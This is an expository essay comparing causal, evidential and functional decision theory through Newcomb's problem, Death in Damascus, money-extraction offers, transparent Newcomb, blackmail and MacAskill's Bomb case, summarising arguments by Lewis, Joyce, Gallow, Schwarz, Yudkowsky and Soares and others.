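Two such hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem, one for a full opaque box and one for an empty one. Let q be the agent's credence that the box is full. Then:

one box: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $0 = $1,000,000 × q

both boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = $1,000,000 × q + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, whether q is 0.01 or 0.99. The scanner's reliability R does not appear in the comparison, because CDT's formula uses the unconditional credence P(K), where EDT's uses a credence conditional on the act. Lewis considered the use of P(K) essential to the definition.

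The scanner's reliability affects how much money the agent expects to get. If the scanner is right nine times in ten and she is sure she will take both boxes, q is 0.1 and she expects $101,000. If she is completely undecided, q is 0.5, and she expects $501,000 from two-boxing and $500,000 from one-boxing. In both cases, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more to her than one-boxing.

Earlier versions of the theory used counterfactual conditionals. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested weighting outcomes by the agent's credence in statements such as "if I were to take one box, the prediction would have been one-boxing". Her act does not cause the prediction, so this credence equals her credence that the predictor forecast one-boxing. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in 1978. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains why Lewis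 wanted something more general. Suppose someone charges you $100 for a bet that pays $1 if you win a coin toss. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, you give zero credence to both "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100". The bet's value is then zero, so the theory permits you to take it. Lewis's hypotheses can instead specify the chance of each outcome.

The agent's choice of counterfactuals matters a good deal when the predictor has read her brain. Under Joyce's first condition, she is certain that she will one-box only if her brain was in the one-boxing state on Monday. She might therefore reason that if she took one box today, Monday's state would have been different and the box would probably be full. Philosophers call such a conditional backtracking because it runs from a present change to a past one. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis sets such conditionals aside. The causal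 theorist holds Monday's state fixed and asks what each act would then cause. Holding that state fixed is harder to justify if determinism is true and the state settles the act.

### Why one-boxers end up richer

The most common objection to CDT is that its followers do badly. Most one-boxers leave with a million dollars and most two-boxers with a thousand, and everyone can see this in advance. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price state the objection in terms of average returns, with a predictor who is right 95% of the time. Neal notes that the same argument seems to apply at 51%, where one-boxers average $510,000 and two-boxers $491,000.

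Lewis replied that two-boxers like him never had a choice about the million. The opaque box was already empty when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper had reached the same conclusion, that if a good predictor rewards irrational choices, irrational people will get rich. On this view, a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 has taken all the money available, and a one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 could have had $1,000 more.

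Lewis did not think this reply should move a committed one-boxer, and he called the dispute a standoff. He tested the reply by imagining a predictor who announces that he will leave the million for anyone he expects to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. If that choice is two-boxing, two-boxers will nearly always find the million, so EDT recommends two-boxing after all. The same happens if the choice is one-boxing. If EDT ranks the two acts equally, neither counts as irrational and the predictor never leaves the million, but then two-boxing is better by $1,000, so the acts are not equal. The announcement therefore contradicts itself however EDT ranks the acts. A predictor can set up a case in which causal theorists expect to end up poor by following their theory, but can do the same to evidential theorists only by surprise.

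The one-boxer can consider that asymmetry a merit of EDT. The two-boxer can answer that it follows trivially from a theory that ranks acts by how much money they lead the agent to expect. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow looks for a measure of success that a causal theorist could accept. In a dialogue between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes, Chloe concludes that rationality is shown by the wealth a person creates in the long run, not the wealth she has. By that measure, the million in Erica's box doesn't count in favor of her choice. But Chloe has to adopt a new causal theory to secure the connection between rationality and long-run wealth creation.

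*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* objects, with some justification, that authors on both sides claim victory without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. It proposes imagining an intervention, perhaps through education, that makes a whole population follow one theory, and comparing the results. With a state-reader, the results depend largely on when the education takes place. If it changes people before the scan, a population of one-boxers gets the millions. If it comes after the scan, the contents of the boxes are already fixed, and teaching everyone to two-box makes each person $1,000 richer.

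Melissa Fusco, in an essay that Gallow discusses in the review of the 2018 collection, observes that causal theorists will gladly take both boxes for the extra money but will be distressed to learn that they did. Fusco defends this as a reasonable form of time bias. The agent chooses by considering what taking both boxes would add, but learning afterwards that she took both gives her evidence that the opaque box is empty.

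### The impersonal Newcomb problem

To get past the standoff, Neal introduces a simpler "impersonal" Newcomb problem alongside the standard one, which someone could also build. He hopes people's ordinary causal intuitions will apply more clearly to the simpler problem, and that they will then reason the same way about the standard one. He also suspects that uncertainty itself inclines people towards one-boxing, an effect Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky discussed in 1992, and that describing a concrete mechanism reduces this effect.

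Neal uses the impersonal problem to reinterpret two decisions that other philosophers have compared to Newcomb's problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people who cannot communicate each decide whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. If the two think alike, one player's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate. Similarly, a person who votes in a large election gains evidence that like-minded people are voting too. Neal thinks both cases resemble the impersonal problem more than the standard one, and that CDT is right to advise refusing to cooperate in the first and staying home in the second. He adds that this holds only on the usual assumptions, which exclude most of the motives people have for cooperating and voting.

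A committed evidentialist can answer any argument that uses a simpler problem to support two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. If the agent's choice in the simpler problem is good enough evidence about the payoffs, the evidentialist will give the one-boxing answer there too. If it is not, the simpler problem lacks the feature that made Newcomb's problem hard. The example is therefore more likely to persuade people who are undecided, or who one-box only because the standard story makes the predictor seem uncanny.

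### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, CDT's advice does not depend on what the agent expects to do, because two-boxing is better whether or not the opaque box contains the money. When no option is better in every state, a predictor who has read the agent can make CDT's advice change as she deliberates.

The standard example is Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus, which Khan used to test Huttegger's model of deliberation. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) uses a version in which survival is worth $1,000 to the agent, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1, and she knows that Death predicts perfectly. If she is sure that she will stay, she is sure that Death is coming to Damascus, so CDT recommends fleeing. If she is sure that she will flee, she is sure that Death is going to Aleppo, so CDT recommends staying.

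James Joyce's solution is for her to keep deliberating. Suppose she begins 90% confident that she will stay. Her credence that Death will be in Damascus is then also 0.9, so staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. These figures are new evidence about what she will do, so she should not act on them yet. Because she follows CDT, the higher value of fleeing should make her more confident that she will flee, and therefore that Death will be in Aleppo. She recalculates with the new credences and repeats the process until further calculation changes nothing.

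The process stops when she is 50.05% confident that she will stay and 49.95% that she will flee. Both acts are then worth $499.50, because the slightly better chance of surviving in Aleppo offsets the $1 fare. This account requires her to have credences about her own acts, and Levi and Spohn deny that a deliberating agent can have them.

This equilibrium does not determine where the agent should go. Joyce holds that she may either stay or travel. Frank Arntzenius, who has a similar account, thinks CDT determines only what she should believe at that point, not what she should do. Soares and Levinstein assume that she decides using a kind of mental coin whose bias matches her credences. The coin seems random to her, but Death has foreseen how it will land. She dies in either city, and about half the time she has paid $1 for the trip. EDT recommends staying, which saves the dollar.

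A causal theorist can say that she would have survived if she had gone to the other city, which is correct if we hold Death's location fixed. Soares and Levinstein call this "cold comfort", since she knew all along that she would not survive.

### The coin that CDT refuses

A similar case gives the agent a way to become less predictable. In Gallow's version, based on one of Ahmed's, the agent must drink one of two vials, one containing water and the other a lethal poison. An evil genius has scanned the agent and put the poison in whichever vial she expected the agent to choose. Her predictions are 60% reliable. For a very small price, the agent may instead choose by tossing a coin. The genius cannot foresee how the coin will land, and if she expected the agent to use it, she tossed a coin of her own to decide where to put the poison.

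Someone who simply picks a vial drinks poison 60% of the time, and someone who uses the coin drinks it 50% of the time. Ten percentage points of survival seem well worth a trivial sum. To see what CDT recommends, suppose that survival is worth $1,000 to the agent and that the coin costs $1. The coin is then worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499, wherever the poison is. The value of each vial depends on her credence that the poison is on the left:

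| Credence that the poison is on the left | Left vial | Right vial | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $700 | $300 | $499 |
| 0.5 | $500 | $500 | $499 |
| 0.6 | $400 | $600 | $499 |

The values of the two vials always add up to $1,000, so at least one is worth $500 or more. CDT therefore never recommends paying for the coin. Choosing a vial is evidence that it contains the poison, so EDT values either vial at $400 and recommends the coin.

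The causal figures would be the same if the genius were always right. Soares and Levinstein discuss a case where Death predicts the agent's own choices perfectly but can only guess how a truly random coin will land. The agent is certain to die unless she uses the coin, which gives her an even chance of living. CDT still values the coin at $499 and one of the cities at $500 or more. Soares and Levinstein doubt that even CDT's firmest defenders would refuse to buy the coin.

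A third case does not involve instability. The agent can go to Damascus or Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If Death meets her on the mountain, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her, so dying there leaves her $500 ahead. If she climbs and survives, she is $1 behind. Wherever Death is, climbing is worse than going to either city, so every standard version of CDT rules it out. Yet against a perfect predictor, climbers finish with $500 and everyone else with nothing. This should not trouble anyone who already two-boxes, because two-boxers have accepted that people who choose an option that is worse in every state can end up better off. The coin case is more of a problem for them, because nobody in it has arranged a special reward for irrational people and the agent only wants to avoid being poisoned.

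### Joyce's defence and Gallow's objection

Joyce accepts that CDT rejects the coin and argues that this verdict is correct. The agent should deliberate until she thinks herself equally likely to choose either vial. The two vials then have the same value, and both are slightly better than the coin. But she cannot choose the left vial in the normal way, because leaning towards it would be evidence that it contains the poison, and the right vial would begin to look better. Joyce says she should stop deliberating and pick. Picking, in his technical sense, is selecting among equally good acts by a process that does not respond to differences in their value. Picking is neither rational nor irrational, and once it has begun she does not reconsider.

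Joyce also explains why people want to buy the coin. He thinks they confuse the agent's decision with a slightly different, two-stage one, in which she first decides whether to use the coin and, if she declines it, chooses a vial later. CDT recommends the coin in the two-stage decision. Her later choice is a future event like any other, and she can predict that it will lead to poison 60% of the time. Declining the coin causes her to face that risk. With the values above, leaving the choice to her future self is worth $400, and the coin is worth $499.

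Gallow, who describes himself as a lapsed causal decision theorist and wanted the defence to work, objects that the two decisions are too similar for CDT to treat them differently. In both, an arational process selects a vial. It begins only after rational deliberation has ended, and it leads to poison 60% of the time. CDT counts this danger when the pick belongs to a later decision but not when it belongs to the present one, and Gallow cannot see why that should matter.

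Joyce's best answer is that the agent's options in the one-stage decision are the left vial, the right vial and the coin, and that "pick a vial" is not one of them. One of the two vials is 60% likely to kill her and the other only 40%. Since she does not know which one she will pick, she considers each 50% likely to be deadly. This is coherent, but it leads to odd advice. Under CDT, she may enter a process that she should pay to avoid if someone offered it to her as an option.

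The defence also depends on what the scanner can read. The genius is right 60% of the time about people who pick, so something in their brains at t0 must influence which vial they reach for. If picking were unpredictable, it would give her an even chance of survival for free, and buying the coin would waste money. Joyce's final step becomes more dangerous as the scanner gets better at reading arational habits.

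### Oesterheld and Conitzer's offer

In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist can blame the predictor for leaving her box empty. That excuse is less convincing when she could walk away and pays to play instead. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, construct an offer with this feature. A seller displays two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may purchase one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both of them believe that her prediction is 75% likely to be correct, and the buyer has no way of randomising that she cannot foresee. His net gain or loss is as follows:

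| | Seller expected box 1 | Seller expected box 2 | Seller expected no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buys box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buys nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box the buyer takes contains the $3 only if the seller's prediction was wrong. His expected return is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so EDT recommends buying nothing.

Let p1, p2 and p0 be the buyer's credences, before he decides, that the seller expected him to buy box 1, box 2 or nothing. Box 1 contains money unless she expected him to buy it, so his credence that it does is p0 + p2. For box 2 it is p0 + p1. These credences sum to 1 + p0, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. That box has a causal value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends buying a box. Once he has paid, the buyer believes, as the seller does, that his box is probably empty.

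Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer she will cancel Tuesday's offer for $0.20. He cannot bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday. He knows he follows CDT, so he expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, and CDT therefore recommends paying the $0.20. He is then certain to lose $0.20, although he could have lost nothing by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of offers that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. An evidentialist on Monday who expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the problem is the purchase that CDT recommends on Tuesday.

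The seller does not have to be very good at predicting. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can profit by replacing the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 60% accuracy, the figure Gallow uses, the range is $2 to $2.50. If she puts $2.25 in the box she expects the buyer to leave, he loses $0.10 on average, but CDT values one of the boxes at $0.125 or more above its price.

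### Can the causal theorist avoid the loss?

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that people are somewhat predictable even when it costs them money, which weakens the reply that a seller could not predict a competent CDT agent even this well. They mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million. If the agent is a deterministic computer program, a seller who knows its source code can predict exactly what it will choose. Denying that such a program can follow CDT would protect the theory from this objection, but the theory could then advise far fewer agents.

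If the buyer has a coin that the seller cannot predict, tossing it to choose between the boxes would earn him money on average. But a buyer who follows orthodox CDT never strictly prefers the coin, so he could break ties alphabetically, as the theory permits, and still lose. The seller might detect when he randomises, either by watching for a coin or by reading his brain activity as he silently recites "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". If she empties both boxes whenever she detects this, he loses money by randomising, and CDT again advises him to buy a box deliberately.

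Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, rejects the assumption that the buyer should use the credences he had before deliberating. He prefers a version of CDT that requires an option to have the highest expected value at the time of choice. By then, a buyer who has settled on box 1 thinks it is probably empty, so he cannot rationally choose it. The same applies to box 2. He cannot rationally decline either, because if he were sure he would decline, he would expect each box to contain $3. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how this indecision will end, each box has an even chance of containing $3, and the buyer makes an average profit of $0.50, while followers of EDT make nothing.

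The reply works less well against a predictor who reads the agent's state. If the seller can foresee how the indecision will end, by Schwarz's own account the buyer has no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. Schwarz finds it intuitive that declining is still better than buying, but can also understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids anything here. On either view CDT does not permit the loss, which answers the original charge. But the second view leaves the buyer without advice, and the first needs a principle beyond maximising causal value at the time of choice.

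Schwarz is more troubled by another case of Gallow's, in which CDT's advice is stable. An agent chooses one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap A for B, B for C, or C for A. A reliable predictor has forecast both choices and put nothing in the agent's predicted final box, $100 in the next box in the cycle, and a $100 debt in the remaining one. Suppose the agent takes A. If she is going to keep it, A probably contains nothing and B contains $100, so swapping would gain her $40. If she is going to swap, A probably contains the debt and B nothing, so swapping still leaves her $40 better off than keeping A. Following CDT, she pays and probably ends up $60 poorer. Followers of EDT keep their first box and break even.

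Schwarz answers that the set-up favours followers of EDT, as Newcomb's problem does, but more subtly. People whom the predictor expects to swap receive a first box containing a debt, while those she expects to keep it receive an empty one. Schwarz is right about this, and his answer returns the argument to the standoff that Lewis described.

Other replies revise CDT. Jeffrey's ratificationist test does not help with the boxes, because none of the buyer's three options passes it. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a buyer who lacks precise credences and judges each option by the least favourable credences he considers reasonable. He might think it reasonable to believe that box 1 is probably empty, and equally reasonable to believe that box 2 is. Each purchase then looks like a loss, so he buys neither box. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because doing so is worth $1,000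 more whatever his credences. This revision keeps the dominance argument and avoids the loss, but the buyer must give up the principle that a rational agent should always accept one of two complementary bets.

*The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (Gallow 2020) proposes a different revision, on which an agent should consider the news an act carries about whether it would make things worse, but ignore the news it carries about how good things already are. The theory's recommendations do not depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each act, so she does not need to find an equilibrium among those credences.

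A CDT agent can treat a predictor of its own choices as reliable. Some critics claim that it cannot, however often the predictor succeeds, but this is false if taken literally. Joyce's agent in Damascus revises her credence about Death's location because she trusts Death's predictions of her. The buyer pays $0.20 on Monday because he believes that the seller is right three times in four. That belief is consistent with his calculation on Tuesday. If he is equally likely to buy either box, he can think each one is 50% likely to contain money and still think that whichever he buys is only 25% likely to contain it.

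The charge is correct about how the agent uses that belief when she compares her present options. In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist can explain why she would pay to become a one-boxer before the scan but two-boxes after it, because she can influence what is in the box only until the scanner examines her. Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer cannot give that explanation, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday, before either of his decisions. He uses her reliability on Monday to work out what buying a box will cost him, but ignores it on Tuesday when he buys one.

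## What functional decision theory advises

Under CDT, the buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example holds the seller's forecast fixed when he compares the boxes. Under functional decision theory, he treats the forecast as varying with his decision, provided the seller made it by working out how the buyer would decide.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats an agent as carrying out a decision function, a fixed rule that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. It advises her to ask which output of this function would have the best results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) describes the right choice as the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm", which may include one that the predictor runs to predict her choice.

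### Subjunctive dependence

If someone adds 6,288 and 1,048 on two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both show 7,336. Neither calculator affects the other, but they match because both compute the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. The predictor and the agent are supposed to share a function in the same way. The predictor might use a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, and errors in the model weaken the dependence without removing it.

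Other correlations do not qualify. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours do not depend on each other, because the second would still be pink if the owner of the first had bought a green one. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case that does qualify, since a clerk who copies down a calculator's answer would have written something else if the sum had come out differently.

A functional theorist can accept the common-cause picture of the forecast and the act. She disagrees with the causal theorist about what to vary when comparing options. The disagreement is easiest to see in the version of CDT that uses Judea Pearl's causal graphs, diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, a CDT agent imagines setting the act by hand, an operation written do(act = A). She updates everything downstream of the act and leaves the rest of the graph alone. FDT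 applies the same operation one step earlier, to the output of the procedure that produces the act:

functional value of A = Σ P(S | do(output = A)) × V(S & A), summed over the states S

Soares and Levinstein summarize FDT's advice as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The agent's graph must therefore contain logical connections as well as causal ones, including an arrow from the procedure's output to the predictor's forecast. FDT takes this graph as given and does not specify how to draw it.

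Suppose a predictor scans the agent's brain, works out from the scan what her decision procedure will output, and is right nine times in ten. The agent first supposes that the procedure outputs one-boxing. In that case she takes one box and the predictor has probably reached the same answer, so the opaque box is full with probability 0.9 and one-boxing is worth $900,000. If she instead supposes that the procedure outputs two-boxing, the opaque box is full with probability 0.1 and two-boxing is worth $101,000, so she takes one box.

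By this point she may be nearly certain that the box is full, but she still doesn't take the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she could take both boxes only if this same procedure ended in two-boxing, and the predictor would probably have foreseen that. Unlike the agents in Skyrms's and Joyce's models, she does not need to revise her credences about her own act as she deliberates.

### How FDT differs from EDT

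FDT gives the same figures as EDT for the scanner. The two theories give different advice in a case called XOR Blackmail. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a demand for $1,000. She receives the demand, which he sends only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will refuse.

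Paying would now be strong evidence that the house is sound, so EDT recommends paying. Under FDT, the output of her procedure affects whether the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites. If the probability of termites is p, her expected cost is $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 × p if she refuses, so FDT recommends refusing, as CDT does. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the tickle defence does not help EDT here, because paying remains good news however well she knows her own motives.

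In Death in Damascus, FDT sides with EDT and recommends staying.

### Three predictors with the same record

Three hypothetical predictors are each right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. The gene predictor tests the agent for a gene that is more common among one-boxers and that she cannot detect herself. The matching predictor scans her brain, finds the most similar scans in an archive of earlier participants, and predicts that she will do what those people did. The computing predictor also scans her brain, but uses the scan to work out which decision procedure her brain carries out, and then computes that procedure's output.

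| Predictor | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Matching | One box | Both boxes | Disputed |
| Computing | One box | Both boxes | One box |

FDT's advice about the gene follows from an example from Soares and Levinstein, in which 99% of blue-eyed people two-box and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this will two-box, because the forecast would have been the same regardless of her decision procedure's output.

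A gene might seem different from eye colour because it could influence how its carriers decide. Soares and Levinstein address this possibility using Joyce's Murder Lesion case, in which an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Twenty percent of people have a brain lesion that makes them bolder and makes their hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss, which is worth −30. Of the people without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit, which is worth 10. Not shooting is worth 0. Two-thirds of shooters therefore have the lesion, and shooters average about −17.

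On the reading of the case that Soares and Levinstein work through, FDT still recommends shooting. The lesion can override the agent's procedure, but it cannot change what a fixed mathematical function outputs. When the procedure does control her, her chance of having the lesion is still one in five, and shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. Soares and Levinstein admit that people who shoot may do worse on average, and attribute this to factors outside FDT's control, much as causal theorists do when two-boxers do worse.

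FDT clearly recommends two-boxing only if the people in the gene predictor's statistics did not follow FDT. If the carriers among them one-boxed because they followed FDT, then supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing means supposing that those carriers two-boxed too, and the predictor would have learned a different rule from the statistics.

This helps explain why the matching predictor is a hard case. It looks up similar scans without computing anything the agent computes, so the archive may be no more than a detailed substitute for eye colour. Soares and Levinstein, however, imagine that Death consults an appointment book listing where each person will be. They hold that if the book is reliable, its contents depend on the agent's procedure, whatever Death's method. Taken literally, that would cover the eye-colour predictor, who is also reliable. They acknowledge in a note that FDT needs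 a more general account of when a prediction depends on an algorithm.

Whether supposing a different choice also changes the archive plausibly depends on why people with similar scans make similar choices. If the people in the archive used the agent's own decision procedure, their choices are past outputs of that procedure, so supposing that it gives a different output changes the archive too. If the scans match because of a brain feature that merely accompanies one-boxing, as the gene does, the archive stays the same. A real archive would probably contain both kinds of match.

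With the standard payoffs, FDT recommends one-boxing even if the forecast depends only slightly on the agent's procedure, because the threshold is the same 0.001 gap as under EDT. Suppose the agent has only 1% credence that the matching predictor's forecast depends on her procedure in the way the computing predictor's does. One-boxing then gains her 0.01 × 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $8,000 in expectation and costs her $1,000. An agent who is unsure whether the forecast depends on her procedure should therefore nearly always one-box, provided there is a fact about whether it does.

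### Which algorithm is the brain running?

The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is such a fact. He asks what FDT advises when the predictor is a very unsophisticated agent who does not understand what she is doing. As she becomes more sophisticated, at some point she stops merely passing on a causal influence and starts running the right sort of algorithm. FDT's advice then switches from two-boxing to one-boxing, even if her reliability and the payoffs stay the same. MacAskill considers any switch point arbitrary.

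If dependence comes in degrees, this objection is manageable. The value of one-boxing then rises smoothly as the predictor improves, and the advice changes where that value passes the value of two-boxing, as EDT's advice does at R = 0.5005. But a theory of degrees of dependence would need a measure of how similar two algorithms are, and Soares and Levinstein say nobody has a full theory of this.

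MacAskill's other objection is that it can be unclear whether two systems run even exactly the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that behaves like ours, except that it shows a minus sign where we would expect none and omits it where we would expect one. Whether the two calculators run the same algorithm depends on what the foreign minus sign means, and MacAskill thinks no further fact settles whether they do.

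The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that a predictor will rarely run an exact copy of the agent's procedure. To get any advice from functional decision theory, the agent must then know what the predictor's different algorithm would have output if hers had output something else. Bentham's Bulldog denies that this question has an answer. The same question arises for brothers and for successive versions of an AI model.

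One repair is for the agent to use credences and ask how much she would expect to get if she learned that her procedure outputs one-boxing. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this brings back EDT's advice to one-box against the gene predictor, because learning that her procedure one-boxes would make her more confident that she carries the gene. Counting only the effects on other *algorithms* does not help, since someone could build an algorithm that tests for the gene and fills the box accordingly.

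One commenter on the essay responds with the example of two programs written in languages that differ only in swapping upper-case and lower-case letters. An agent can prove that translating between the languages never changes what a program does. If she supposes that her own program cooperates with its counterpart in a Prisoner's Dilemma, she can deduce that the counterpart cooperates too. This works well when the agent can prove that the programs are equivalent, but nobody has a proof of this kind about a human brain and an archive of scans.

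### Pragmatic FDT

A "pragmatic" version of FDT from 2026 does not rely on a definition of sameness. The agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. She then looks for processes that probably match her own decision process, and works out which choice would be best if those processes changed along with hers. She allows for the chance that they don't really match, in which case the world behaves as CDT assumes. If the new choice still has a higher expected value than CDT's, she adopts it.

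Two processes match if a reversible translation of inputs and outputs turns one into the other. MacAskill's calculators match because adding or removing a minus sign converts either one's answers into the other's, whatever the sign was meant to express. The agent can look for matches by ordinary means, such as inspecting code, trying many inputs to find one on which the two processes diverge, or running randomised trials to find out whether a predictor relies on a superficial correlation.

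This version of functional decision theory recommends two-boxing against a gene and one-boxing against a predictor who simulates the agent. Against a shrewd human judge of character, it usually recommends two-boxing. Its advice can switch several times as predictors improve, because it changes wherever a match that the agent can exploit appears or disappears. Under this version, two agents may also be right to choose differently if they differ in their ability to find matches.

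The advice about the shrewd judge seems too cautious for the standard payoffs. If an agent would otherwise expect to be read as a two-boxer and leave with $1,000, she gains by one-boxing whenever the chance of a match exceeds about one in a thousand. She can avoid this conclusion only by ignoring unlikely matches, but then she needs a cut-off for "unlikely", which brings back an arbitrary boundary.

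Pragmatic FDT suggests a way to investigate the matching predictor. Before the scan, experimenters could persuade a randomly chosen half of the participants to two-box. If the forecasts change accordingly, the predictor is tracking how people decide, which a genetic test would not do. But this shows only that changes made before t0 affect the forecast, which causal theorists never denied. They dispute the further step of treating the forecast as something the agent can still vary at t1.

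### When the agent can see what was predicted

FDT's most surprising advice is for agents who already know the prediction. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see inside both boxes. One box contains $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If the agent does see two full boxes, CDT and EDT recommend taking both, for $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. FDT recommends taking only the $1,000,000.

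The reason lies in how FDT handles observations. An EDT or CDT agent who sees the million updates her credences and then compares her options in a world where the box is full. An FDT agent uses the observation to identify which output she is now choosing, namely her procedure's response to a full box. She then evaluates that response across all the situations in which it matters, including the predictor's forecast. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, and she would take both boxes on finding the million missing, the values are:

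one-boxing on seeing the million: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

two-boxing on seeing the million: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from the value of information. An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold before approaching the transparent boxes, but an FDT agent would gain nothing from one. EDT recommends one-boxing when the agent cannot see inside, and the predictor would foresee this. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a rational agent should expect to be worse off for learning a relevant truth.

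Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls some of the recommendations of functional decision theory (FDT) insane. He had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. In his main example, someone can avoid ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who will pay. FDT says to refuse, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this person is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

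Schwarz also challenges the claim that FDT agents do better. If we compare agents whose boxes have the same contents, CDT agents always leave with $1,000 more. FDT agents come out ahead only if we also count how much more often they find the million. Schwarz agrees that this would matter to an engineer designing an agent, but doesn't agree that it shows which choice is rational. The engineer could instead build a CDT agent with enough pride to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer.

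In another of Schwarz's examples, Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. CDT agents in his position lead happier lives. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* quotes Heighn, who defends FDT, as replying that the case is unfair because it stipulates that the father follows FDT. The reply has some force, because if each man's father had instead shared his son's theory, most of the CDT agents would not exist.

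### Bomb

Following FDT's advice does the agent much more harm in MacAskill's Bomb. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes a version in which an agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a live bomb that will kill her if she takes that box. A predictor put the bomb there because he expected her to take Right on seeing a bomb in Left. If he had expected her to take Left, he would have left it empty. He errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She is the last person in the universe, she has a happy life, and nobody will ever predict her again.

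FDT recommends taking Left. An agent whose procedure outputs Left on seeing the bomb will almost never see one and keeps her $100, whereas one whose procedure outputs Right almost always pays the $100. If she values her life at $10 million, the risk from outputting Left costs her 10⁻¹⁷ dollars in expectation. Outputting Right would be better only if she valued her life at more than $10²⁶.

Planning to take Left unless she sees a bomb, as one commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay proposes, does not help her. The predictor forecasts what she will do when she sees the bomb, and under that plan she would take Right, so he plants it.

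Bentham's Bulldog objects that the rarity of the agent's situation is irrelevant, because she is certain that Left will kill her and that Right will cost $100. A disposition to take Left may well be good to have, but Bentham's Bulldog and other critics distinguish between having a good disposition and acting rationally.

Defenders reply that we should judge a policy as a whole, not by its worst case. For example, a ransomware extortionist who can predict a company's response, and who loses money if it refuses to pay, will attack only if he expects payment. A policy of refusing therefore prevents nearly all attacks. Occasionally he misjudges the company and it loses its data, but few people would call the policy foolish because of that loss.

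The comparison is persuasive about which policy to adopt, but a real company also has an ordinary causal reason to refuse, because it expects to face more extortionists and refusing today protects its reputation. In the version of Bomb where the agent is the last person in the universe, she has no such reason. A defender has to explain why someone who knows she is in the one bad case should die for a benefit that exists only in the other cases. Some defenders answer that she cannot rule out being the predictor's simulation, in which case her choice would decide whether the real agent finds a bomb.

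Bomb also depends heavily on the stated error rate. An actual person who saw the bomb and felt inclined to take Left should think it far more likely that someone had misled her about the predictor than that she was its one error in a trillion trillion. Taking Left would then be a mistake under all three theories.

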